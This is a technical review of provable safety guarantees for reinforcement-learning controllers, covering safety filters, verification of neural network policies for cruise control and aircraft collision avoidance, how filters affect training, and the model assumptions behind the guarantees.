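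### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee requires an exactly known, deterministic model of the form f(x) + g(x)u. The experiments used the same model for the filter and the simulated robot, so they didn't test what happens when the model is wrong, for example because it leaves out wind. Yun and colleagues suggest that a differentiable simulator could replace the equations, but the inequalities would then be approximate and need extra margins.

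The robot must also start inside the enlarged set. The tests ensured this by simulating the backup policy from each candidate start and rejecting any from which the policy failed. A drone that switches on the filter just below the ceiling may have no guarantee, since the backup policy could not recover from about 31% of the tested states there.

The theorem also assumes that the inequalities hold at every moment of the simulated recovery, but the program checks only a finite number of moments. For the quadrotor, it checks 101 points, 0.02 s apart. The drone's vertical acceleration can't exceed about 49 m/s², so if the drone is below the ceiling at two neighbouring points, it can rise above the ceiling between them by at most 49 × 0.02²/8 m, or about 2.5 mm. Lowering the ceiling in the program by that amount would cover this error.

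Holding each action constant for 0.02 s is harder to account for, because the inequality applies only at the instant when the filter picks the action. Yun and colleagues assume a sufficiently fast update rate but don't calculate whether 50 updates a second is enough. With an exact model and a verified base set, a designer could restore the proof at each update by adding the recoverability test from model predictive shielding, which covers the full step.

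### From ten variables to a working robot

Counting ten state variables overstates the difficulty of the main quadrotor test. Whether the drone can stay below the ceiling depends only on its height, vertical speed and two tilt angles, not on its horizontal position, horizontal speed or compass heading. These four variables form a self-contained system, so a grid with 100 points per axis would need 10⁸ points, which an ordinary computer can store.

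A second test is better evidence that the method scales. Yun and colleagues added walls 1 m to either side of the drone, so sideways position, sideways speed and heading also matter. A grid over all seven variables would need 10¹⁴ points. They redesigned the base set and retrained both policies, after which all 10,000 episodes were safe and a decision took 0.82 ms.

Many practical robots have more state variables. The quadrotor model assumes that the drone reaches any requested rotation rate instantly, and treating the three rotation rates as state variables instead would bring the total to 13. An arm with seven joints has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint. A four-legged robot with twelve joints has 36, including the position, orientation and motion of its body. The simulated humanoid that Achiam and colleagues trained without a hard guarantee had 102.

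Computing time is unlikely to limit the method at these sizes. The time taken by the most time-consuming part of the simulation grows with the cube of the number of state variables, so going from 10 to 36 variables multiplies it by about 47. A grid with 100 points per axis would need 10⁵² times as many points for the same increase.

Legged robots pose a different problem because their speeds change abruptly when a foot hits the ground. The matrix Ψ relies on a small change in the present state causing only a small change in the simulated future, which can fail if that change determines whether a foot lands or slips.

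The filter simulates a single trajectory of the backup policy when the model is exact, but disturbances such as wind or an uncertain load would require it to show that every possible trajectory reaches the base set safely. It would then need reachable sets like those of Shao and colleagues or Kochdumper and colleagues. The wider these sets grow during the recovery, the fewer states the filter can accept.

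## Can the trained network itself be proved safe for unlimited time?

A trained network that passes a safety proof can act without a safety filter, which would otherwise have to run for as long as the machine does. The proof covers the network together with the machine it controls, known as the closed loop. With continuous actions, such a proof has succeeded for a simple cruise control, except in a small region where the car still needs a backup brake.

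### From a fixed number of steps to all of them

Computing reachable sets forward in time can prove safety only for a finite number of steps, however long the program runs. The program starts with the set X₀ of all starting states and computes a set X₁ that contains every state the closed loop can reach in one step. It then computes X₂ from X₁ in the same way, and continues. If none of the sets up to X₁₀₀ contains a failure, the system is safe for 100 steps, but the proof doesn't cover step 101. Each set may also include states that the system can't reach, so the sets may eventually include a failure that the real system would avoid.

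An inductive invariant proves safety for unlimited time. It is a forward-invariant set, meaning the closed loop never leaves it, and it contains all starting states and no failure states.

The forward computation can find such a set. If at some step k the new set Xₖ lies entirely within the union of the earlier sets X₀ to Xₖ₋₁, and that union contains no failures, then the union is an inductive invariant. The system moves from each set into the next, and from Xₖ₋₁ it moves into Xₖ, which the union already contains. The barrier checks with a fixed controller, discussed earlier, prove the same kind of property.

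### Agents with two actions

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021), Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker present what they describe as the first method for proving RL agents safe for unlimited time. Their program encloses the reachable states in polyhedra. The designer chooses in advance which directions the faces may point in. This choice, called the template, can determine whether the proof succeeds.

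One task is cruise control behind a car that drives at a constant 28 m/s. Boxes, which bound each variable separately, did not capture the gap between the cars, so the computed set of reachable states soon included a collision. Octagons also bound sums and differences of variables, so they captured the gap. However, they also bounded the cars' absolute positions, which increase forever, so no new set ever fitted inside the earlier ones. The proof succeeded with a custom template that bounded the gap and the speeds but ignored absolute position.

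The program computes the next set by taking each action separately and solving an optimisation problem for each direction in the template. Integer variables record which neurons are switched on. If the equations of motion are nonlinear, the program divides the states into small intervals and bounds the result for each one.

Bacci and colleagues tested networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons and allowed 300 s per proof. The averages below cover only the successful proofs.

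| Task | State variables | Agents proved safe | Steps until the sets closed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing (boxes) | 2 | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Cruise control | 6 | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
| Cruise control with sensor noise | 6 | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Balance a pole, 0.001 s steps | 4 | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Balance a pole, 0.02 s steps | 4 | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

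The drop from 20 to 5 doesn't necessarily mean that few agents stay safe when the sensors are slightly wrong, although the paper interprets it that way. The method is inconclusive when an enclosure touches a failure, so some of the other 17 agents may also be safe.

The published starting conditions for cruise control are also inconsistent with the result. The car starts at 36 m/s, 8 m/s faster than the car ahead, and can brake at only 1 m/s². The gap shrinks by 8²/2 = 32 m before the speeds match, but the smallest starting gap is 30 m. No agent could be safe starting from that gap, so either the tests used different numbers or the proofs contain an error.

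In all three tasks the agent chooses between just two actions. Bacci and colleagues mention continuous actions only as a possible extension.

### A proof in two parts

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) separates the proof about the machine from the proof about the network. Its method, VerSAILLE, uses differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of the program α. If α is a loop that may repeat any number of times, the formula covers unlimited time.

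For cruise control, the method works as follows:

1. The designer writes a control envelope, which specifies the permitted actions in each state without choosing between them. The car may always brake fully. It may choose another acceleration if it would still be able to brake in time at the next decision.
2. The designer proves the envelope safe with a theorem prover. The proof needs an invariant, which here is p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B), where p is the gap, v the relative speed and B the braking limit.
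3. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that tests whether an action is permitted in a given state.
4. A network verifier checks that the network's action passes this test in every state of the invariant.

The envelope's proof then extends to the network by induction. If the system is in the invariant, the network picks an action that the envelope permits. The proof shows that this action causes no collision before the next decision and that the system is still in the invariant at that point, so the same argument applies to every later decision. The proof also covers the continuous motion between decisions, for which a sampled barrier filter needs a separate bound.

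The invariant is the stopping-distance set from the car-and-wall example, except that the wall now moves at a constant speed. With the earlier numbers, the network's acceleration at 27.5 m and 20 m/s must stay below about 1.95 m/s². The verifier has to prove that the network obeys the corresponding limit at every other state in the set. As with a shield, the designer must already know a safe set.

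### Checking curved constraints

The fourth step is difficult because the formula contains squares and many alternative cases, while standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed form. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curved constraint between straight pieces and divides the inputs into regions that don't overlap. A standard verifier then searches each region for inputs where the network might break the rules.

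Some of these are false alarms caused by the straight pieces. To remove them, Mosaic relies on a ReLU network being exactly linear within each small region the verifier reports. It substitutes this linear function into the original curved constraint and uses an exact solver to check whether a real violation exists. The solver handles only the network's few inputs instead of all its neurons. Mosaic is complete, meaning it reports a network as unsafe only if a real violation of the formula exists.

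### A network that chooses the acceleration

The cruise-control network has four layers of 64 neurons and outputs a continuous acceleration. The verifier found that it chose an unsafe acceleration for about 3% of inputs, and a simulation started in one of these unsafe regions ended in a crash. Teuber and colleagues retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the runs in those regions. The new network passed verification everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with relative speeds close to zero, where an emergency brake has to take over. Their comparison of tools nevertheless lists the network as safe for unlimited time in 100% of the state space.

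This check took 124 s. They also tried four existing tools that compute reachable sets forward, on just 0.009% of the states. Only NNV proved anything, taking 711 s to show that an earlier version of the network was safe for 0.1 s.

They then tried to prove the invariant with NNV. NNV can't represent the curved edge of the safe set, so they had to leave out the states near that edge, which are the most dangerous. With one choice of settings, NNV incorrectly verified part of the original network that was known to cause crashes.

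The infinite-time guarantee covers only gaps up to 100 and relative speeds up to 200, and the proof discards any run that leaves this range. If the car falls too far behind, the network may accelerate in a way that nobody has checked and return too fast to stop. The braking limit is 100, which is more than ten times what a real car can achieve if the units are metres and seconds. As with the cruise control of Bacci and colleagues, the proof assumes that the car ahead never brakes, so it does not cover the most obvious danger in traffic.

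### Collision warnings for aircraft

The largest test used neural networks that tell a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons and picks one of nine advisories, so the actions are discrete. Teuber and colleagues used an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. They examined encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, and checked each previous advisory separately.

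| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
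| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

In one unsafe case, the network issues an instruction to climb and then reverses it, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. The number of regions doesn't measure how likely such cases are, because each region is a piece of the input space on which the network is linear, and some pieces are tiny.

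The two safe results don't make the whole system safe either, because a new advisory moves the system to a different row of the table, and six of the eight rows are unsafe. The checks also leave out the "clear of conflict" advisory. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search found failures even after the two advisories in the safe rows.

These networks have 270 neurons each, the most that Teuber and colleagues had verified. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. None of the four steps requires discrete actions, but the team's clearest success with continuous actions, the cruise control, has only two state variables.

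### Making the network simple near the danger

A designer can also make a network easier to check by restricting the function it computes near the unsafe states. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) requires the policy to be affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant, in a buffer next to those states, but lets it be as complex as training makes it elsewhere. To keep it affine there, the training program adjusts the biases in each layer so that no neuron switches on or off inside the buffer.

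The method handles a constraint of the form c·s ≤ b, where s is the state, c a fixed vector and b a number. The buffer contains the states where c·s is between b − r and b. Suppose that an affine model predicts the rate of change of c·s throughout the buffer with an error of at most ε. The policy passes the check if, at every corner of the buffer,

rate of change of c·s ≤ −2ε.

At the corners, the affine model then predicts a rate of at most −ε. With an affine policy, this prediction is an affine function of the state, so it is largest at a corner and at most −ε throughout the buffer. The true rate is at most ε higher than predicted, so it is never positive and the system can't cross the buffer. If the controller works in discrete steps, the buffer must also be wide enough that the system can't jump over it in one step.

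For the car facing the wall, neither the distance alone nor the stopping-distance limit is a suitable constraint, because the distance has relative degree two and the stopping-distance limit is curved. The cautious straight-line limit v ≤ 0.4d from the discussion of barrier functions works. The affine policy a = −0.4v keeps v − 0.4d constant, so it passes with ε = 0.

Bouvier and colleagues don't need the equations of motion, but they estimate ε by fitting an affine model to sampled transitions. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee fails. They acknowledge this, and that training may never produce a policy that passes.

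Their first test was a simulated pole on a cart with four state variables. The constraint forbade the pole from tilting further outwards while its angle was between 0.1 and 0.2 radians. The network with the affine buffer passed the check after 1,180 episodes, while an ordinary network trained the same way never did. A pole that starts upright can reach 0.1 radians only by tilting outwards, and therefore enters this range already violating the constraint. So the theorem doesn't show that the pole stays up, and Bouvier and colleagues claim no guarantee for the angle itself.

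In the second test, a simulated arm with seven joints had to reach a target below a box-shaped obstacle. Over 500 episodes, it never touched the obstacle and reached the target 93.4% of the time. The same kind of network trained without a penalty for violations avoided the obstacle in only 41.6% of episodes, so the affine buffer alone doesn't make a policy safe.

The arm's perfect record comes from testing and does not follow from the theorem. The theorem covers one flat boundary, but the obstacle has six sides. According to the published dimensions, the bottom of the buffer is level with the bottom of the obstacle, so there is no buffer underneath. At 95% confidence, the test rules out only violation rates above 0.6%.

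The number of corners also limits the method. A box in ten dimensions has 1,024 corners, but the four-legged robot mentioned earlier has 36 state variables, and a box in 36 dimensions has about 69 billion corners.

### Proof or filter?

A verified network needs no extra component at run time, and Bouvier and colleagues' policy runs as fast as any other network of its size. Verification also shows where a policy can fail, which testing may not. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship past obstacles in gusty wind, and the airship flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. The verifier then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to a crash only after rare sequences of gusts, which did not occur in the test flights.

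This approach offers no protection during training, and the designer needs a new proof after each update. But with VerSAILLE, the proof about the machine stays valid, so the designer has to repeat only the network check. For the retrained cruise control, this took one to five minutes, depending on the settings, which is practical for an occasional update but not for a network that keeps learning on the road.

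A failed proof also leaves the designer without a usable controller, whereas a filter can make even an untrained network safe. Retraining worked for the cruise control, but it isn't guaranteed to work in general. Researchers have developed methods for repairing faulty networks directly, but mostly for classifiers, generative models and policies with discrete actions, according to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026).

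The main obstacle is the size of the network. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools still accept only shallow or moderately deep networks with piecewise-linear activations, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. They expect researchers to accept weaker guarantees in order to verify such policies. A filter avoids this problem because its proof doesn't depend on the network.

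The two approaches can also be combined, as in the retrained cruise control. Full braking is always permitted there, so a rule that brakes in the small unverified region completes the proof within the tested range. Elsewhere in that range, the network can act without a filter.

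## What does a safety filter do to learning?

A filter can keep even an untrained network safe, but it also changes the data the network learns from. When the agent proposes an action, the filter may replace it with another, and the reward then comes from the replacement. This can slow training or produce a worse policy, although a 2025 theorem shows that a good enough filter does not reduce long-run performance.

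### Three ways to impose a safe action set

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to turn a proposed action a into a safe one. Suppose the car is 27 m from the wall at 20 m/s. It can choose accelerations from −8 to 3 m/s², but only those from −8 to 0 are safe. The agent proposes 2.

Action replacement keeps safe proposals and discards unsafe ones:

executed action = a if a is safe, and ψ(s) otherwise.

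The function ψ can return a fixed fail-safe action, here −8 m/s², or a random action from the safe set, which averages −4 m/s².

Action projection picks the safe action â that minimises the distance ‖â − a‖. For the car, this is 0 m/s².

Action masking maps the agent's whole range onto the safe set. If the full range runs from L to U and the safe range from l to u, the executed action is

l + (a − L) × (u − l)/(U − L).

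A proposal of 2 becomes −0.73 m/s². Unlike the other two methods, masking also changes safe proposals. For example, a proposal of 0 becomes −2.18.

With several actions, this formula applies to each one separately, so the safe set has to be a box. Krasowski and colleagues also require the box to have the same centre as the full range. For the car, that centre is −2.5 m/s². At 27 m, the largest safe interval centred there runs from −5 to 0 m/s², which leaves out full braking. At 26 m, −2.5 m/s² is unsafe, so no such interval exists. The formula would work for the car without the centring requirement, but few safe sets with several actions are boxes. Stolz and colleagues later extended masking to more general shapes.

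The choice of method also affects which actions the agent tries. If an untrained agent at 27 m picks evenly from the full range of actions, 27% of its proposals are unsafe. Projection turns all of them into 0 m/s², the riskiest safe action. One step at constant speed then takes the car to 25 m, where only full braking is safe. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row likewise left the agent with very little choice. Random replacement swaps each unsafe proposal for an action drawn evenly from the safe set, which encourages exploration but makes less use of what the agent has learned.

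### A benchmark on two balancing tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on their pendulum and two-dimensional quadrotor tasks. Within each task, every filter used the same control-invariant set. The quadrotor has six state variables, two inputs and a bounded random disturbance. Three algorithms used continuous actions: SAC, twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second version of PPO and a deep Q-network chose from finite lists of actions. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds.

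No filtered agent violated the safety constraints, during training or afterwards. Without a filter, the trained quadrotor agents with continuous actions had violation rates of 94% to 96%.

The next table gives the quadrotor's mean reward after training, where values closer to zero are better. The percentages show how often the filter changed the action. In the penalty columns, the agent lost reward during training whenever the filter changed its action.

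| Algorithm | Random replacement | Random replacement, penalty | Projection | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.15 (5%) | −0.15 (5%) | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.28 (10%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) |
| PPO, finite list | −0.13 (2%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) |

Replacement earned the most reward on average across the five algorithms, and the penalty improved the average for both replacement and projection. Neither advantage holds in every row, and with PPO the standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.16 are as large as many of the differences. Masking did better than any other filter with TD3 (−0.16) but poorly with continuous PPO (−0.43). On the pendulum, most methods ended with similar rewards.

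The designer also has to decide whether the agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one executed. Recording the executed action worked badly with PPO, even though it seems more accurate. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy. With random replacement and the finite list, recording the executed action lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42, and the filter intervened 82% of the time instead of 2%. Krasowski and colleagues recommend recording the proposed action with a penalty where possible.

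These tasks probably favour random replacement, because the safe set surrounds the position the agent is trying to reach. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether filters reduce performance, because the unfiltered agents with continuous actions barely learned the task, scoring between −0.86 and −0.90. Unfiltered PPO with a finite list of actions did learn it. It scored −0.11, the same as replacement with a penalty and better than projection.

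### Many proposals, one action

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains that projection can hinder learning by mapping different proposed actions to the same safe action, which it calls action aliasing. At 27 m, for example, proposed accelerations of 0.5, 2 and 3 m/s² all become 0 m/s², so they lead to the same next state and the same reward.

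Aliasing is a problem for algorithms such as TD3, which improve the policy by following a slope. A critic network learns q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Training then changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

(change in action per change in θ) × (change in q per change in action).

If the critic is accurate, q is the same for every proposal from 0 to 3 m/s², so the second factor is zero. Suppose the best action is to brake at 2 m/s². An agent that proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² gets no signal in this state to change its proposal, so the car keeps holding its speed.

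When actions have several dimensions, projection removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. The agent can still learn to move along the boundary, but not into the interior. At a corner of the set, projection can remove the gradient in several directions at once.

A fixed fail-safe action causes even more aliasing, because every unsafe proposal in a given state has the same result. Masking avoids aliasing as long as the safe set has nonzero width, because different proposals then lead to different actions.

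### Should the filter be part of the environment or the policy?

A designer can treat projection as part of the environment. The critic then evaluates proposed actions and has to learn the filter's effect from data. The filter can instead be the last layer of the policy, as in Yun and colleagues' method, so that the critic evaluates only executed actions and training differentiates through the filter.

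Markgraf and colleagues prove that, for convex safe action sets, the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is in the policy or the environment, but aliasing affects training differently in the two cases. With the filter in the policy, the learning signal is multiplied by the filter's slope. For the car at 27 m, this slope is zero for every proposal above 0, so the signal disappears. With the filter in the environment, the signal disappears completely only if the critic is perfect. A real critic is a neural network with some error, which can leave a slope that helps the agent escape the flat region.

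The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction,

w × ‖proposed action − executed action‖²,

where w is a weight. With the filter in the environment, the program subtracts this from the reward. The critic then learns that a proposal of 3 m/s² is worse than one of 0.5.

With the filter in the policy, changing the reward can't restore the missing slope, so the program has to add the penalty directly to the policy's training objective. The penalty pulls proposed actions towards the edge of the safe set, but its pull fades to zero there, so it can't move them further inside. Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that predicts all future penalties. An action well inside the safe set may lead to fewer corrections later, so this critic can move the policy away from the edge.

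The table gives mean returns for these versions, tested with TD3 on four tasks, where higher is better. The columns with a remedy show returns for the best of four weights.

| Task | In environment | In environment, penalty | In policy | In policy, direct penalty | In policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Planar quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
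| Navigation among obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Home energy management | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three of the four tasks, and several training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, it matched or beat the environment version on every task, but training took about 4 to 12 times as long. The penalty critic did best where acting safely mostly also helps with the task. The direct penalty did best at navigation, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles and the best safe action usually lies on the edge of the safe set.

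Penalties in the environment helped on only two tasks, which qualifies the earlier benchmark's recommendation. On the pendulum, with a penalty weight of 2, the agent learned to avoid every filter intervention at the expense of the task, and its return fell from −11.5 to −45.5.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both placements produce identical updates for some algorithms with random policies, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C). A2C needs neither slope because it makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, and its critic rates states instead of actions. A2C can still learn badly behind a filter. On the pendulum, it had a return of −177 and needed 170 corrections per episode. A direct penalty on the policy's average action raised the return to about −7.

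### Exact gradients through the filter

TD3 learns from trial and error how a small change in an action would alter the reward, but a differentiable simulator can calculate this directly. Walter and colleagues combined safety filters with training that uses such a simulator. The calculation multiplies three effects: how the policy's parameters change the proposed action, how the proposed action changes the executed action, and how the executed action changes present and future rewards.

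Projection is a serious problem here because there is no inaccurate critic between the filter and the policy. If the useful direction is perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, the middle factor removes it completely and training can stall indefinitely. Walter and colleagues use the same squared penalty to restore a signal.

They also tested the ray mask of Stolz and colleagues, which moves each proposal along a straight line towards the centre c of the safe set:

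executed action = c + (a − c) × (distance from c to the safe edge)/(distance from c to the edge of the full range).

For the car at 27 m, c is −4 m/s². The edge of the safe set is 4 m/s² above c, and the edge of the full action range is 7 m/s² above it. The ray mask therefore changes a proposal of 2 m/s² to −0.57 m/s², with a slope of 4/7 instead of zero. Walter and colleagues prove that the ray mask preserves a signal in every direction wherever it is differentiable, except in a tiny region around the centre.

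The signal can still be weak. At 26 m the safe range is narrower, and the slope for proposals above the centre falls to 0.22. The mask also changes safe actions, turning −2 into −2.86 m/s² at 27 m. Walter and colleagues' curved version of the mask changes safe actions less, turning −2 into −2.04, and squeezes unsafe ones closer to the edge of the safe range. Finding the centre of the safe set can take a lot of computation when the designer knows only the safe states.

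In tests on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a home energy system, Walter and colleagues report that agents trained with filters performed as well as or better than agents trained without them. But the average returns exclude runs that failed to converge, so they overstate what a designer can expect from a single run. Even without a filter, the learning algorithm they used did much worse than PPO on the energy task, probably because random noise disrupted the gradients.

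### Why a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter does not lower the best achievable reward. Such a filter φ replaces each unsafe proposed action a with a safe action φ(s, a) and leaves safe actions unchanged in every state s of Ω*, the largest control-invariant set without failures.

An agent trained behind this filter faces a modified problem in which each proposal a has the effects and reward of φ(s, a). Its best achievable value V satisfies

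V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state)],

where r is the reward and γ the discount factor. As a runs through all possible actions, φ(s, a) runs through exactly the safe ones. The equation is therefore the same as

V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)],

which describes the best policy that never risks failure. (With continuous actions, the maximum may be a limit that no single action reaches.) Because γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the equation has only one bounded solution, so both problems have the same best value.

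When the machine runs the trained policy through the same filter, it gets exactly the return that the policy got in the modified problem. If the policy's return is within ε of the best possible in that problem, the filtered policy is within ε of the best safe policy. The agent needs no information about the filter.

The equations depend only on which actions the filter can output, so the argument also applies to a mask that can output every safe action, even though a mask changes proposed actions that are already safe.

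The theorem has several premises:

- A perfect filter exists, which requires knowing Ω* and the safe actions exactly.
- Every training episode starts in Ω*.
- The dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. In traffic, the state would therefore have to include the other vehicles.
- Rewards are bounded.

Oh and colleagues also show that an algorithm proven to converge on all problems of this type will converge on the filtered problem too, provided the proof's other conditions, such as the agent exploring enough, still hold. The result adds no guarantee for algorithms that lack a convergence proof. The proofs the paper cites include one for Q-learning with a table of values, which is far simpler than training a neural network with continuous actions.

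### Tests with imperfect filters

Oh and colleagues tested the idea in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A car with two driven wheels had to reach a goal among four pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square wall in the other. Its observations had 72 and 40 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so the researchers used RL to train a fallback policy and a network that estimates how safe a state is. They built two filters from these.

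The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate and switches to the fallback when the estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter works like model predictive shielding. It simulates up to 100 steps of the fallback and counts a near standstill as the safe ending.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in five training runs per task. The value-based filter had some, because the network makes errors, but fewer than CPO or SAC without a filter. Its results may be slightly optimistic, since Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the best return and fewest violations.

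Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final returns of the unfiltered ones. On the goal task, the filtered agents and plain SAC earned almost the same return. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster and ended with a clearly higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter prevented the crashes that come with driving fast near a wall, so the agent spent its training on useful attempts.

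Neither filter is perfect, so these tests don't confirm the theorem directly. The rollout-based filter rejects an action if its fallback policy can't stop within 100 steps afterward, even if another policy could stay safe. It also needs a simulator that matches the robot. The results show that an imperfect filter can still leave enough freedom for these tasks.

### Why filters can still hurt performance

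Most real filters forbid some safe actions, so the theorem is consistent with reports that filters hurt performance. For these filters, the same argument shows only that the agent can approach the best policy the filter allows. This fits Yun and colleagues' lane-keeping test, where the vehicle followed its curve much more closely with their larger safe set than with a simple barrier function. Forbidding safe actions probably also explains part of the drop in goals reached with Wang's highway filter in reacting traffic, because that filter assumed vehicles ahead might brake fully at any moment.

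The theorem also concerns the limit of training. It doesn't bound how long an agent takes to get there, or guarantee that a gradient method gets there at all. In Markgraf and colleagues' quadrotor task, both placements used the same safe set and had the same best achievable value, but their mean returns were −49.4 and −66.3. The filter's restrictions can't explain that difference, so it must come from training.

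Adding a filter only after training can cause a further loss. An agent trained without the filter may keep proposing unsafe actions, making the machine switch back and forth between the agent's choices and the filter's corrections. Walter and colleagues warn that such a policy may rely on unsafe states and may never have learned a safe alternative. Oh and colleagues' result requires the same filter during training and in use.

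## What assumptions does the guarantee depend on?

A filter that works perfectly in its model can still let a real machine fail. The guarantee applies to the machine only if its brakes are as strong as the model predicts and no obstacle appears where the model has none. Engineers can test or relax these assumptions, but each remedy reduces performance or certainty.

### Does the model cover the real machine?

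The usual remedy for model error is to use a conformant model, which predicts a set of possible behaviours large enough to contain whatever the real machine does.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) define a model as reachset-conformant if, for every permitted starting state and input sequence, its reachable set contains every output the real system could produce at each time step. If a conformant model's reachable set does not overlap the failure set, the real system cannot enter the failure set either.

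Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) explain in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems* that a simulation relation, which is stricter than reachset conformance, covers the entire state space. This can be too restrictive when only a few outputs matter for safety. Reachset conformance lets the designer choose a simpler internal structure for the model. Fewer properties transfer from the model to the machine, but collision avoidance still does.

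Lützow and colleagues build a conformant model in three steps:

1. They fit an ordinary model that predicts a single output.
2. They add uncertain terms, such as an unknown force or a sensor error, which may take any value in a set W.
3. They record test runs and choose W so that every measurement lies inside the reachable set, while keeping the reachable sets as small as possible.

The definition covers every possible run, but the third step checks only the recorded ones. A theorem partly closes this gap. If the third step fits p parameters to n runs, the model covers a complete new run with an expected probability of at least

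1 − p/(n + 1).

The new run must be exchangeable with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same mix of conditions.

Lützow and colleagues tried this on a car brake on a test bench. They fitted six parameters to six runs, with the brake disc cold, hot, wet or corroded. The model also covered two runs they had held back, but the formula guarantees coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or about 14%. They acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need far more tests. Reaching 99.9% would take 5,999 runs. Even then, the theorem wouldn't apply to gentler braking, because all the recorded runs used the same pressure command.

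Coverage of 99.9% per run is also far from a hard guarantee. Over 1,000 independent braking manoeuvres, the model would have about a 37% chance of covering them all. A manoeuvre outside the model does not necessarily end in a crash, but the proof does not apply to it.

Changing the machine can void the guarantee too. When Lützow and colleagues doubled the gain of the brake's pressure controller, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed between 0.2 and 0.4 s, so they enlarged W to cover the new measurements. Until such measurements exist, an engineer can only widen W by judgement, without a statistical guarantee.

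Experiments on two robot arms show how a model can fail outside its data. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) recorded one arm hitting a wooden board at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s. The resulting model covered every measurement at three speeds in between. At 0.25 m/s, above the arm's normal working range, the impact tilted the arm's mounting and the measurements fell outside the predicted set. Adding one recording at that speed fixed the model, but the model's allowance for errors in the contact force grew by 56%.

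They also extended the original model to the second arm using a single recording at 0.2 m/s. At 0.1 m/s, some of that arm's positions still fell outside the prediction, by less than 0.2 mm and for 0.05 s. A small safety margin would cover this error, but the designer has to know to add one.

A designer can instead test the complete system without relying on a conformant model. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this for agents with continuous actions. They first test a safe controller while adding random changes to its actions, then let the agent choose changes of the same size, and finally test the trained agent. If N independent runs are all safe, then with confidence

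1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

at least a fraction 1 − ε of all runs is safe. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a million fails takes about three million clean runs. At one minute each, that is almost six years of testing. A simulator is faster, but then the simulator has to match the machine. The result also assumes that the distribution of the system's behaviour doesn't change over time.

### What wider bounds cost

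Making W larger covers more of what the machine might do but, as in the earlier example with wind, leaves fewer safe states. If a disturbance can push the car forward with up to w m/s², its stopping distance from speed v is

v²/(2 × (8 − w)).

At 20 m/s, the car needs 25 m to stop without disturbances, 50 m for w = 4 and 200 m for w = 7. If w exceeds 8, the brakes can't hold a stationary car in place. The disturbance could then push the car into the wall from any distance, so the safe set is empty and no filter can guarantee safety.

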